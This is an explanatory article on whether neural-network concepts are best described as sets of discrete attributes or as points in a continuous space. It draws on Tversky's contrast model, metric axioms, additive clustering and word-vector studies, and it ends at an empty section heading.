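# Are concepts in neural networks sets of discrete attributes or points in a continuous space?

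## What does it mean for a concept to be a set of attributes or a point in a space?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. After training, a robin in the input produces a characteristic pattern of numbers inside the network, even though no programmer wrote an entry for "robin" into it. Researchers treat that pattern as the network's concept of a robin.

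Such patterns have two common descriptions. In the first, a pattern is a set of yes-or-no attributes (is an animal, flies, has feathers), each of which a robin shares with some things and not with others. In the second, it is a position in a continuous space, close to the positions of sparrows and far from those of lorries, with no natural list of attributes behind it. The disagreement is older than today's networks. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) proposed collections of features as an alternative to the spatial models of earlier psychologists. The two descriptions overlap a good deal, and simple arithmetic shows where.

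### Activations, vectors and similarity

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, mostly from the activations of the previous layer. The activations of a whole layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which can also be treated as a point in a space. Two numbers specify a place on a map, and three specify a place in a room. A thousand numbers specify a point in a space that nobody can picture, but where the usual rules for lengths and angles still hold. This activation space has one dimension for each neuron in the layer (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025), and inputs that produce similar activations lie near one another in it.

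Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, obtained such vectors for pictures by running 120 photographs of animals through image classifiers and keeping the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. For two of the classifiers, this gave a table with one row per photograph and 4,096 columns. For words, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, placed each word in a short template sentence and averaged the activations over the pieces of text that make up the word. A vector of this kind, or an average of several, is a concept representation.

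Some papers use "concept vector" for a direction instead of a position. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, takes a model's average activation over the arguments the model labels valid and subtracts its average over those it labels invalid. The resulting vector points from "invalid" to "valid" and does not encode any single argument.

Two vectors can be compared by their dot product, their cosine or the distance between them. The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places and zero when they are at right angles. It also increases with the vectors' lengths, and Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, gives this bias toward long vectors as the reason for using the cosine. The cosine is the dot product divided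 by both lengths. Distance is the length of the straight line between the two points.

A similarity matrix is a table with a row and a column for every item and the similarity of each pair in the cells. Its values can come from any of these measures or from people's ratings. Peterson and colleagues paid online workers to rate the similarity of all 7,140 pairs of animal photographs from 0 to 10, collected ten ratings per pair, and compared the averages with the dot products from the networks.

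However, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, a similarity matrix alone doesn't show why two concepts are similar. In their example, a dog may be closer to a cow than to a car because of animacy, naturalness, size, shape or something nobody has thought of.

### Four items and three attributes

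Three attributes can describe a robin, a dog, an aeroplane and a car: *animal* (3), *flies* (1) and *machine* (2), where each number is a weight for how much the attribute counts. The robin is an animal and flies, the dog is an animal, the aeroplane flies and is a machine, and the car is a machine. Models of this kind assume that people represent things by "a set of discrete properties" (Navarro and Lee, 2004, *Common and distinctive features in stimulus similarity*).

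In a common-features model the similarity of two items is the summed weight of the attributes they share. Write $f_{ik}$ for a number that is 1 if item *i* has attribute *k* and 0 if it lacks it, and $w_k$ for the weight of the attribute. Then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

The product $f_{ik} f_{jk}$ equals 1 only if both items have the attribute, so only the weights of shared attributes count. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) gives this formula as the core of additive clustering, a family of methods that infer attributes and weights from a similarity matrix.

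We can now build a vector for each item, with one coordinate per attribute. Each coordinate is the square root of the attribute's weight if the item has the attribute, and zero otherwise. The robin becomes (√3, 1, 0), the dog (√3, 0, 0), the aeroplane (0, 1, √2) and the car (0, 0, √2). The results for the six pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Shared attribute | Summed weight | Dot product | Distance |
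|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin, dog | animal | 3 | √3·√3 + 1·0 + 0·0 = 3 | 1 |
| robin, aeroplane | flies | 1 | √3·0 + 1·1 + 0·√2 = 1 | √5 |
| robin, car | none | 0 | √3·0 + 1·0 + 0·√2 = 0 | √6 |
| dog, aeroplane | none | 0 | √3·0 + 0·1 + 0·√2 = 0 | √6 |
| dog, car | none | 0 | √3·0 + 0·0 + 0·√2 = 0 | √5 |
| aeroplane, car | machine | 2 | 0·0 + 1·0 + √2·√2 = 2 | 1 |

The summed weights and the dot products agree in every row because each term $w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$ in the formula equals $(\sqrt{w_k} f_{ik})(\sqrt{w_k} f_{jk})$, which is one term of a dot product. This works whenever no weight is negative, and Peterson and colleagues describe the same step as a rescaling of the features. With three attributes, the four items sit at four of the eight corners of a box whose edges have lengths √3, 1 and √2. If the weights are equal, the box is a cube, or a hypercube when there are more than three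 attributes.

Every attribute list is therefore also an embedding, meaning a placement of the items as points in a space.

The distance column gives the squared distance between two items, which is the summed weight of the attributes that exactly one of them has. The robin and the aeroplane are as far apart as the dog and the car, even though the first pair shares an attribute and the second shares none. So whether two items count as similar can depend on the measure, even when everyone agrees on the attributes.

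The converse does not hold: not every embedding is an attribute list in disguise. Two points in opposite directions from the origin have a negative dot product, and no sum of non-negative weights is negative. Place two items on a line, to take another case, at 1 and at 2. Their dot product is 2, while the dot product of the first with itself is 1. Under a common-features model an item cannot share more weight with another item than it has in total, so no set of attributes reproduces these numbers. (Studies of similarity often leave out the comparison of an item with itself, and then only the other entries can count against the model.)

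### Turning the axes

Rotating all four vectors by 30 degrees in the plane of the first two axes leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged.

| Item | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (1.73, 1, 0) | (1, 1.73, 0) |
| dog | (1.73, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.87, 0) |
| aeroplane | (0, 1, 1.41) | (−0.5, 0.87, 1.41) |
| car | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, the dot product of the robin and the dog is 1·1.5 + 1.73·0.87, which is still 3 up to rounding. The other five dot products are also unchanged, as are all the distances and cosines. But the first coordinate, which used to be either 1.73 or 0, now takes four different values, and the second takes three. Only the third still looks like an attribute, because the rotation didn't change it. Another 30-degree rotation, in the plane of the second and third axes, gives every column four different values.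 Anyone who saw only the final table would call it a continuous embedding and have no reason to suspect three attributes.

Let the vectors be the rows of a matrix *X*, so that the similarity matrix $XX^T$ holds all their dot products. For any rotation *R*, $RR^T$ is the identity matrix, so $(XR)(XR)^T = XRR^TX^T = XX^T$. The similarity matrix does not depend on *R*, so nobody can recover *R* from it without a further assumption. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most measures for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, also ignore rotations, because their users care more about distances and angles than about single neurons.

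Requiring every entry to be zero or one is one such further assumption. *Bayesian biclustering for microbial metagenomic sequencing data via multinomial matrix factorization* (2020), which addresses the same problem in microbial data, proves that under a mild condition, any rotation or reflection that turns one table of zeros and ones into another only reorders its columns. This determines which attributes to report if there are any, but it is not evidence that attributes exist.

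The attributes are also still present in the turned table. In the original, *flies* was the direction (0, 1, 0), which the first turn carries to (−0.5, 0.87, 0). The dot product of each turned item with this new direction is 1 for the robin and the aeroplane, which fly, and 0 for the dog and the car, which don't. An attribute can therefore be a direction in the space without being one of its axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this as its working picture of neural networks in general, with features as directions in activation space. The hard part is finding the directions when they aren't given in advance.

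### Values, axes and the number of dimensions

The question "Attributes or a space?" combines three questions, and the attribute description may well be right about a network on one of them while the spatial description is right on another.

The similarity formula works with either two-valued or graded features. Peterson and colleagues remark that with two-valued features it is additive clustering, and with continuous ones it is close to factor analysis, which explains correlations by a few graded factors. They used graded activations. Peterson and Griffiths instead used the zeros and ones from an image classifier with a binary last hidden layer. With non-negative weights, these explained between 31 and 56 per cent of the variance in people's similarity ratings, depending on the kind of object. They judged this comparable to the earlier results with graded features, though generally somewhat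 lower. Psychologists who write about common features usually mean something an item has or lacks, while in work on neural networks a feature is usually a direction along which an input can lie more or less far. Even a graded activation doesn't prove that the concept is graded, since *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cautions that the strength of a feature's activation does not always match the amount of the property in the input.

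Elhage and colleagues argued that some parts of a network need not have preferred axes. If we apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to a model's word vectors, and the inverse transformation to the weights that read them, every coordinate changes but the model's output stays the same. They counted the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, among the parts without preferred axes. They contrasted it with layers that apply a non-linear function to each unit separately.

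de Varda and colleagues tested this on the residual streams of 12 language models. They gave two models the same 627 sentences, paired each unit of one with the unit of the other whose activations correlated with it best, and measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. Then they rotated the axes at random and repeated the comparison. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. That is a tiny drop, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and similar drops appeared when they compared the models with brain scans and with linguistic properties. The best rotation they could find, on the other hand, did far better than the models' own axes. Their term for this is "partially canonical".

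A space can have preferred axes even when its coordinates vary by degree. The linguistic properties in the same study included people's graded ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight, touch or taste, and the models' own axes matched these ratings better than random axes did. Mahner and colleagues also work with graded dimensions, on which an item can take any non-negative value. Requiring non-negative values is enough to exclude the 30-degree turn above, which gave the aeroplane a coordinate of −0.5, while still letting coordinates vary by degree.

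The example had three attributes in three dimensions, but a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each input uses only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

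In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) base their theory on a definite list of directions, of which each input uses only a handful. For example, a headline about Djokovic's win over Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory, but almost none of the countless other things a text might be about. The directions an input uses are close to a list of attributes, except that each direction has a graded strength.

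### Why the answer matters

The question matters in practice for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If a network builds its concepts from a fixed set of attributes, researchers could in principle list those attributes, count them and change them one at a time. In the example, subtracting the direction *flies* from the robin gives exactly the dog, and subtracting it from the aeroplane gives the car. De Varda and colleagues mention that researchers already steer language models in roughly this way, by adding a feature's vector to the activations or subtracting it. If the values are graded, researchers must also decide how much to subtract. If no axes or directions are preferred, any list of attributes is one of infinitely many that fit equally well, and nothing singles out its entries as the ones the model uses.

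Elhage and colleagues tie a complete list of features to safety. Checking every feature and ruling out the mechanisms that deception would need would help researchers be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive. This is only possible if a complete list exists, which remains an open question. Peng and colleagues argue that one does, but concede that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding it, learn different features when only the random starting point of their training changes.

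## Why did psychologists explain similarity by shared features?

Geometric models dominated the theory of similarity until the 1970s, and their standard tool was multidimensional scaling. This method takes a table of dissimilarities, such as people's ratings of how different two colours look, and arranges the items as points whose distances match the table as closely as possible. The version that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1962 uses only the order of the dissimilarities. A program moves the points until the pairs that people find more dissimilar lie further apart, or until it can no longer improve the match in the number of dimensions the researcher allows. The researcher then tries to interpret the axes of the resulting map, which usually has two or three dimensions.

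Many psychologists thought such maps suited colours and tones. Tversky argued that faces, countries and personalities differ in many qualities rather than along a few scales. More generally, he objected that using any map, however many dimensions it has, means accepting certain rules about distance.

### The metric axioms

Write $\delta(a,b)$ for the distance between the points that stand for items *a* and *b*. Distances obey three axioms.

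- Minimality: $\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0$. Every item is at distance zero from itself, so all items are equally similar to themselves.
- Symmetry: $\delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a)$.
- The triangle inequality: $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c)$. A detour through *b* is never shorter than the direct route.

Minimality fails for some common measures of similarity. The chance that people call two identical stimuli "same" varies with the stimulus, and in recognition experiments people often identify an object as a different one more frequently than as itself.

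Tversky's own experiments gave evidence against symmetry. He picked 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When 69 students chose between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea", 66 preferred the first. That could be just a habit of speech, so he had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of all the pairs on a 20-point scale, with each pair shown to the two groups in opposite orders. On average, the students gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

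The same asymmetry appears in people's mistakes. In another of these experiments, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other, one of which was a standard they knew in advance, and pressed a key to report whether the two were identical. They mistook the other letter for the standard in 17.1 per cent of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4 per cent when the other letter contained the standard. Older data on Morse code show a similar asymmetry. In 336 of 555 comparisons of signals of different length, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first, while in 181 the reverse was true. The differences are modest, and Tversky kept symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

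Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He conceded that this doesn't refute the axiom. Ratings of dissimilarity have no fixed zero, and adding a large enough constant to every entry in a table of them will make it satisfy the triangle inequality.

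### The contrast model

Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of sets. Let *A* and *B* be the attributes of *a* and *b* (he called them features, and most of his were two-valued). Then

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

where $A\cap B$ contains the attributes they share, $A-B$ those that only *a* has and $B-A$ those that only *b* has. The function *f* gives the weight of a set, which we can take to be the sum of the weights of its attributes. More salient attributes weigh more. The three constants are zero or positive.

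He derived this formula from assumptions about what makes one pair of things more similar than another. The main ones are that similarity depends only on these three sets, that it rises with shared attributes and falls with unshared ones, and that each set contributes independently of the other two. By the second assumption, for instance, the block letter E should be more similar to F than to I, because it shares more lines with F.

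An example with invented numbers shows how the model produces asymmetry. Suppose North Korea and China share attributes with a total weight of 4. North Korea's other attributes weigh 1, and China's weigh 5 because people know more about China. Let θ = 2, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Comparison | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea to China | 2·4 − 1·1 − 0.5·5 | 4.5 |
| China to North Korea | 2·4 − 1·5 − 0.5·1 | 2.5 |

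The asymmetry arises only if one country has more total weight than the other and α is larger than β. Tversky justified the second condition by arguing that someone who judges how similar *a* is to *b* focuses on *a*, so the attributes that only *a* has count for more. If the question is how similar *a* and *b* are to each other, α and β should be equal and the asymmetry should disappear.

The model also has to predict similarity from attributes that people list. One group of students rated the similarity of 12 vehicles, and another group had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristics. The number of listed attributes that two vehicles shared had a correlation of 0.68 with their rated similarity. When Tversky weighted the attributes by how many students had mentioned them, the correlation rose to 0.84, and it reached 0.87 when he added the unshared attributes. This is fairly strong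 evidence for the model, since he did not use the ratings to choose the weights.

Another experiment also conflicted with the idea of one fixed map, on which the more similar pair could not also be the more different. One group of students chose the more similar of two pairs of countries, and another group chose the more different. In the first group, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and 70 per cent of the second group chose the two Germanies as well. The contrast model allows this if people give more weight to shared attributes when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew a lot about both Germanies, so they had many shared and many unshared attributes to consider.

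In the second experiment, students picked the country most similar to Austria from three options. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that attributes gain weight when they help sort the options into groups. A spatial model could reproduce the effect by stretching some axes and shrinking others, but it would need a new map for every set of options.

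The same flexibility worried some critics. Murphy and Medin observed in 1985 that if the weights change with context and task, two objects have no single degree of similarity. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify attributes by noticing similarities, so attributes can't be a prior, context-free basis for similarity. This second criticism is more troublesome for anyone studying what a network has learned, because the psychologists could ask their students to list attributes, whereas a network provides only its activations.

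### Shared attributes, unshared attributes or both

When α and β are zero, the contrast model becomes the common-features model of the robin example, which additive clustering uses. When θ is zero and α = β = 1, it becomes the distinctive-features model, in which only unshared attributes count and the dissimilarity of two items is $f(A-B) + f(B-A)$. *Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) presented a program that draws the distinctive-features model as a tree with extra marks for overlapping groups.

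The distinctive-features model obeys all three metric axioms. An item has no unshared attributes with itself, the sum of unshared attributes is the same in both directions, and any attribute that separates *a* from *c* must also separate *b* from one of the two. A theory of attributes can therefore also be a theory of distances, so rejecting the axioms is not in itself a reason to believe in attributes. The asymmetry in the contrast model comes from unequal values of α and β.

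The common-features and distinctive-features models can each be rewritten as the other for a symmetric table of similarities between different items, although they look like rival accounts of what people attend to. Shmuel Sattath proved in an unpublished 1976 note that every symmetric contrast model has an equivalent with only distinctive features, and he and Tversky examined the relation between the two models in a 1987 paper. The robin example shows how to turn distinctive features into common ones. Its attributes were *animal* (3), *flies* (1) and *machine* (2), which gave the robin a total weight of 4, the dog 3, the aeroplane 3 and the car 2. To convert the model, we double the three attribute weights and add four new attributes: *is not the robin* (4), *is not the dog* (3), *is not the aeroplane* (3) and *is not the car* (2).

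| Pair | Unshared weight, old list | Shared weight, old attributes doubled | Shared weight, new attributes | Total shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin, dog | 1 | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 11 |
| robin, aeroplane | 5 | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 |
| robin, car | 6 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| dog, aeroplane | 6 | 0 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| dog, car | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| aeroplane, car | 1 | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 11 |

In every row, the last column is 12 minus the first number. A common-features model with seven attributes therefore fits exactly the same data as a distinctive-features model with three. To convert a common-features model into a distinctive-features model, we halve the weights and give each item a private attribute, with more weight for items whose original attributes had less total weight. If all items have the same total weight, no new attributes are needed in either direction.

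Goodness of fit alone therefore can't tell us whether people compare items by the features they share or by the features they don't. The choice still matters because the two models can produce different lists of attributes from the same table of similarities. Hardly anyone would propose that a mind or a network represents *is not the robin*, but that judgement rests on plausibility rather than on the similarity data.

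### How the spatial account was repaired

Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that the perceived distance between two items depends on how crowded the space is around each of them. In her distance-density model,

$$\bar d(a,b) = d(a,b) + u\,\rho(a) + v\,\rho(b)$$

where *d* is the ordinary distance, ρ(*a*) is the density of points around *a*, and *u* and *v* are constants. If *u* is larger than *v*, an item in a crowded region seems further from an isolated item than the isolated item seems from it. The model also accounts for failures of minimality, because $\bar d(a,a) = (u+v)\rho(a)$ differs from item to item. Its central prediction has not always held up, though. Bokeria (2023) tested it with similarity judgements on a new set of stimuli that varied along one dimension, and found no support for the claim that density affects similarity.

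Robert Nosofsky replied in 1991 by keeping similarity symmetric and attributing the asymmetry to a bias that belongs to individual items. Some stimuli are more salient or come to mind more easily than others, and this affects how often people confuse or name them, in addition to any effect of similarity.

Both proposals are algebraically close to the contrast model. If weights add up, $f(A-B)$ is $f(A)$ minus $f(A\cap B)$, and the contrast model becomes

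$$s(a,b) = (\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A) - \beta f(B)$$

The first term is symmetric and, as in the robin example, a sum of shared weights is also a dot product of two vectors. Each of the other terms depends on only one item. Krumhansl's formula has the same form, with density in place of total weight, and so does a symmetric similarity with an added bias. Asymmetric judgements therefore show that some property of the individual items affects the comparison, but not whether the symmetric part comes from attributes or from positions in a space.

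### Counting nearest neighbours

Amos Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson proposed a different test in 1986, which counts how often each item is the nearest neighbour of another. This number can't be large in a space with few dimensions. If two points in a plane both have *i* as their nearest neighbour, they must lie at least 60 degrees apart as seen from *i*, since otherwise one of them would be closer to the other than to *i*. At most six points can therefore have *i* as their nearest neighbour, or five if we exclude ties. The limit is two on a line and twelve in three dimensions.

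Attributes impose no such limit. For example, the category name "fruit" could have only the attributes that twenty fruits all share, while each fruit has one more of its own, with weight 1. If distance is the total weight of the attributes that two items don't share, each fruit is at distance 1 from the name and distance 2 from every other fruit, so the name is the nearest neighbour of all twenty.

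The geometric limit is high, and points from a smooth distribution rarely get near it. Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, therefore studied how the counts should be distributed under various spatial and non-spatial models. Ignoring ties, every item has exactly one nearest neighbour, so the average count is always one. Their measure of centrality is the average of the squared counts, which is higher when the counts are concentrated on a few items. If each of 21 items is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, centrality is 1. In the fruit example it is (20² + 1²)/21, or about 19.

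Tversky and Hutchinson applied the analysis to 100 data sets. Most of the perceptual data sets, such as those on colours or sounds, stayed within the bound for a sample of points in a low-dimensional space, but many of the conceptual ones exceeded it. The largest discrepancies arose when the items included a focal element, such as the name of their category. The result partly supports both sides, since maps with few dimensions describe many perceptual stimuli well but tend to fail for concepts that form hierarchies.

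### Attributes as hypotheses

In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed a Bayesian account that covers both kinds of stimuli. They started from generalisation, in which somebody learns that item *x* has a new property and wonders whether *y* has it too. The property could belong to any of many sets of items, and each set is a hypothesis with some probability. The chance that *y* has the property is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain both items, divided by the total probability of those that contain *x*.

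If we treat each hypothesis as an attribute and its probability as a weight, this chance is $f(X\cap Y)/f(X)$. Tversky had already listed the same expression as a special case of his ratio model, a variant of the contrast model in which similarity is

$$\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}$$

With the weights from the robin example, the chance that a property of the dog extends to the robin is 3/3, because the dog's only attribute is *animal*, which the robin shares. The chance that a property of the robin extends to the dog is 3/4, because the property might belong only to things that fly. The asymmetry therefore arises without assuming anything about attention.

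A different choice of hypotheses makes generalisation depend on distance. Suppose the items are whole numbers and the hypotheses are all runs of three consecutive numbers, with equal probability. Three of them contain 4: {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. Two of these also contain 5, one contains 6, and none contains 7. Generalisation from 4 therefore falls with distance, from 1 at 4 itself to 2/3 at 5, 1/3 at 6 and 0 at 7, although every hypothesis either contains a number or doesn't. With runs of many lengths, the decline becomes a smooth curve. Tversky similarly noted in 1977 that a chain of overlapping sets can represent tones that differ only in pitch.

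The theory also explains where the weights come from. If examples are drawn at random from the true set, any given member is more likely to be drawn from a small set than from a large one, so smaller sets get more weight. Peterson and Griffiths later looked for this effect, called the size principle, in similarity ratings.

On this account, attributes and a space differ in which sets are available. Similarity behaves like nearness if the sets are intervals along a dimension, and like overlap between lists of attributes if the sets cut across one another in no particular order. This makes it harder to refute one side, since enough two-valued attributes can reproduce a continuous dimension as finely as we like.

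### Word vectors and the old objections

The same dispute arose when language researchers began to represent words as vectors. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum based tests on word association norms, for which about 6,000 people wrote down the first word that came to mind in response to a cue. In more than 85 per cent of the pairs, one direction of association is at least ten times as probable as the other. People also associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". Latent semantic analysis, an early method that compresses counts of words in documents into vectors, failed to reproduce these patterns with cosine as the measure of similarity. A topic model, which describes each word by its probabilities under a set of topics, did better.

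Nosofsky's idea reappears in Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia's reply, *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (2011). They pointed out that producing a word means choosing among competitors, so they divided the cue's similarity to the response by the sum of the cue's similarities to its closest competitors. In one of their spaces, "baby" is the 22nd most similar word to "stork", while "stork" is the 9,279th most similar to "baby". The cosine is the same in both directions, but "stork" has far more competitors as a response to "baby" than "baby" has as a response to "stork".

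Across 38,740 asymmetric pairs, two of the three spaces predicted the direction of the asymmetry much better than chance and about as well as the topic model. Latent semantic analysis did no better with the choice rule than without it. Word frequency alone predicted the direction as well as the two successful spaces did, so the result shows little more than that a spatial model can predict these asymmetries. One of the successful measures also divides the number of times two words occur together by the number of times either occurs. If we count each document once, this is Tversky's ratio model with α = β = 1 and documents as the attributes.

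Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests with Word2Vec and GloVe, the best-known word vectors of the time. Word2Vec is a small neural network that learns to predict a word's neighbours in text, and GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. Because the cosine is symmetric by definition, they also converted the vectors into probabilities:

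$$p(w_2|w_1) = \frac{\exp(w_2\cdot w_1)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot w_1)}$$

The numerator is still the same in both directions, so the ratio of $p(w_2|w_1)$ to $p(w_1|w_2)$ depends only on the two denominators. Each word has one denominator, a single number, as in Krumhansl's and Nosofsky's proposals.

They then took chains of three words in which the first was strongly associated with the second and the second with the third. In the human data, the first and third words often had almost no association, even in the strongest chains. The topic model and plain co-occurrence counts reproduced this, but Word2Vec and GloVe did not, even with the probabilities. Nematzadeh and colleagues attributed this failure to the geometric constraints on vectors. Word2Vec did predict the overall strength of associations better than the topic model. They could try only the default settings for GloVe trained on their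 own texts, but they also tested the large ready-made versions of both Word2Vec and GloVe.

The triangle inequality is a weaker constraint than this explanation suggests. For example, "belt" could have the vector (1, 1), with one coordinate for astronomy and one for clothing, while "asteroid" has (1, 0) and "buckle" has (0, 1). Then "belt" has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, and their cosine with each other is zero. "Belt" is at a distance of 1 from each of them, and they are 1.41 apart, which satisfies the inequality. Jones and colleagues had made the same objection to the earlier tests. The axiom limits how far apart "asteroid" and "buckle" can be, but it doesn't require them to be close. Word2Vec and GloVe failed because of where training placed the words, and other vectors could pass the test. The topic model's success isn't evidence for two-valued attributes either, since its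 probabilities are graded.

Word2Vec and GloVe also give each word a single vector, so "belt" has to lie near words for both astronomy and clothing. Later language models compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so "belt" in a sentence about asteroids can be far from "belt" in a sentence about trousers. These models also predict the next word using conditional probabilities, which need not be symmetric.

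### Nearest neighbours in hundreds of dimensions

The nearest-neighbour argument is much weaker for networks, because the limit on how many points can share a nearest neighbour rises with the number of dimensions. If we put the word "fruit" at the origin and each of the twenty fruits at distance 1 along its own axis, every fruit is 1 away from the word and 1.41 from every other fruit, so twenty dimensions are enough for a perfect map. The ready-made word vectors that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested had 300 dimensions, and the image classifiers of the previous section had layers of 4,096 neurons. Even more points fit if they don't have to lie at right angles to each other. In 24 dimensions, up to 196,560 points can share a nearest neighbour if we allow ties.

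Spaces of this size also tend to produce such points, known as hubs, even when the data has no categories. The squared distance from a point *y* to a candidate neighbour *x* is $|x|^2 + |y|^2 - 2x\cdot y$, and only $|x|^2$ and $2x\cdot y$ differ between candidates for the same *y*. If the points have *n* independent standard normal coordinates, $|x|^2$ varies between candidates with a variance of 2*n*, and $2x\cdot y$ with a variance of about 4*n*. A third of the variation thus comes from the candidate's own length, which is the same for every *y*. In a high-dimensional space, a point slightly nearer the centre than the rest therefore tends to be closer to all the others, and it can become the nearest neighbour of very many of them. Cosines remove the effect of length, but hubs can still form when the vectors share a common direction, because a point close to that direction has a high cosine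 with nearly every other point.

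## How are attributes recovered from a table of similarities?

Tversky asked students to list the attributes of vehicles and predicted similarity from their lists. Additive clustering instead starts with a table of similarities and finds the attributes and weights that would produce it. Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie introduced the first version, ADCLUS, in 1979.

### The model

ADCLUS is the common-features model with a constant added:

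$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k f_{ik} f_{jk} + c$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the predicted similarity of items *i* and *j*, and *m* is the number of attributes. The membership $f_{ik}$ is 1 if item *i* has attribute *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the attribute's nonnegative weight. The constant *c* is the same for every pair, so it acts like an attribute that every item has. It is needed because similarity ratings have no natural zero, as Tenenbaum explains in *Learning the structure of similarity* (1996). The researcher usually chooses *m*, and a program searches for the memberships, the weights and the constant.

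In this model an attribute is the set of items that have it, or cluster. Older clustering methods required any two clusters to be separate or nested. Tenenbaum's counterexample is the similarity of countries, since the communist, African and French-speaking ones need not form separate or nested groups. ADCLUS lets clusters overlap in any way. The program returns only sets and weights, so the researcher must work out what the members of each set have in common.

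To make two items also count as more similar when both lack an attribute, one can add a second attribute shared by all the items without the first, as Ruml notes in *Constructing Distributed Representations Using Additive Clustering* (2001).

The usual measure of fit is the share of the variance in the similarities that the model explains. But Lee (2002), in *A Simple Method for Generating Additive Clustering Models with Limited Complexity*, repeats a warning from Shepard and Arabie that additive clustering can fit any table of similarities exactly. One way is to set *c* to the lowest similarity in the table and give each pair of items a private attribute that makes up the difference. Ten items then need up to 44 attributes, one for every pair except the least similar, and these only restate the table. A good fit is therefore informative only if there are few attributes. Shepard and Arabie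 suggested explaining at least 80 per cent of the variance with no more than about as many weights as items.

### Why the search is hard

Each attribute is one of the $2^n$ subsets of *n* items. Ten items have 1,024 subsets, but twelve of these are useless as attributes. The empty set and the ten single-item sets affect no pair, and the full set adds the same amount to every pair, as the constant already does. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight attributes from the other 1,012. With 26 items, there are about 67 million subsets.

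If we knew the memberships, we could tell which weights enter each predicted similarity and find their values by least squares, with the condition that no weight is negative. Most programs therefore guess the memberships, solve for the weights, and then alternate between changing some memberships to reduce the error and solving for the weights again.

The robin example shows how this can go wrong. The observed similarities are 3 for robin and dog, 2 for aeroplane and car, 1 for robin and aeroplane, and 0 for the other pairs. We allow three attributes and keep *c* at zero.

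| Step | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Best weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | robin, dog | dog, aeroplane, car | nobody | 3, 0.67, 0 | 3.67 |
| Remove the dog from the second | robin, dog | aeroplane, car | nobody | 3, 2, 0 | 1 |
| Give the third to the robin and the aeroplane | robin, dog | aeroplane, car | robin, aeroplane | 3, 2, 1 | 0 |

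After the second row, no single change of membership reduces the error. Giving the third attribute to the robin alone leaves the error unchanged, because an attribute needs two members to affect any similarity, and every change to the first two attributes increases it. A program that makes one change at a time would stop there, having found *animal* and *machine* but not *flies*.

The programs for additive clustering differ mainly in how they avoid such dead ends, and none is guaranteed to find the best solution. There may also be more than one best solution. For a related problem with entries of +1 and −1, *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* (2026) describes cases where the solution is unique and a fast algorithm finds it.

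### Three algorithms

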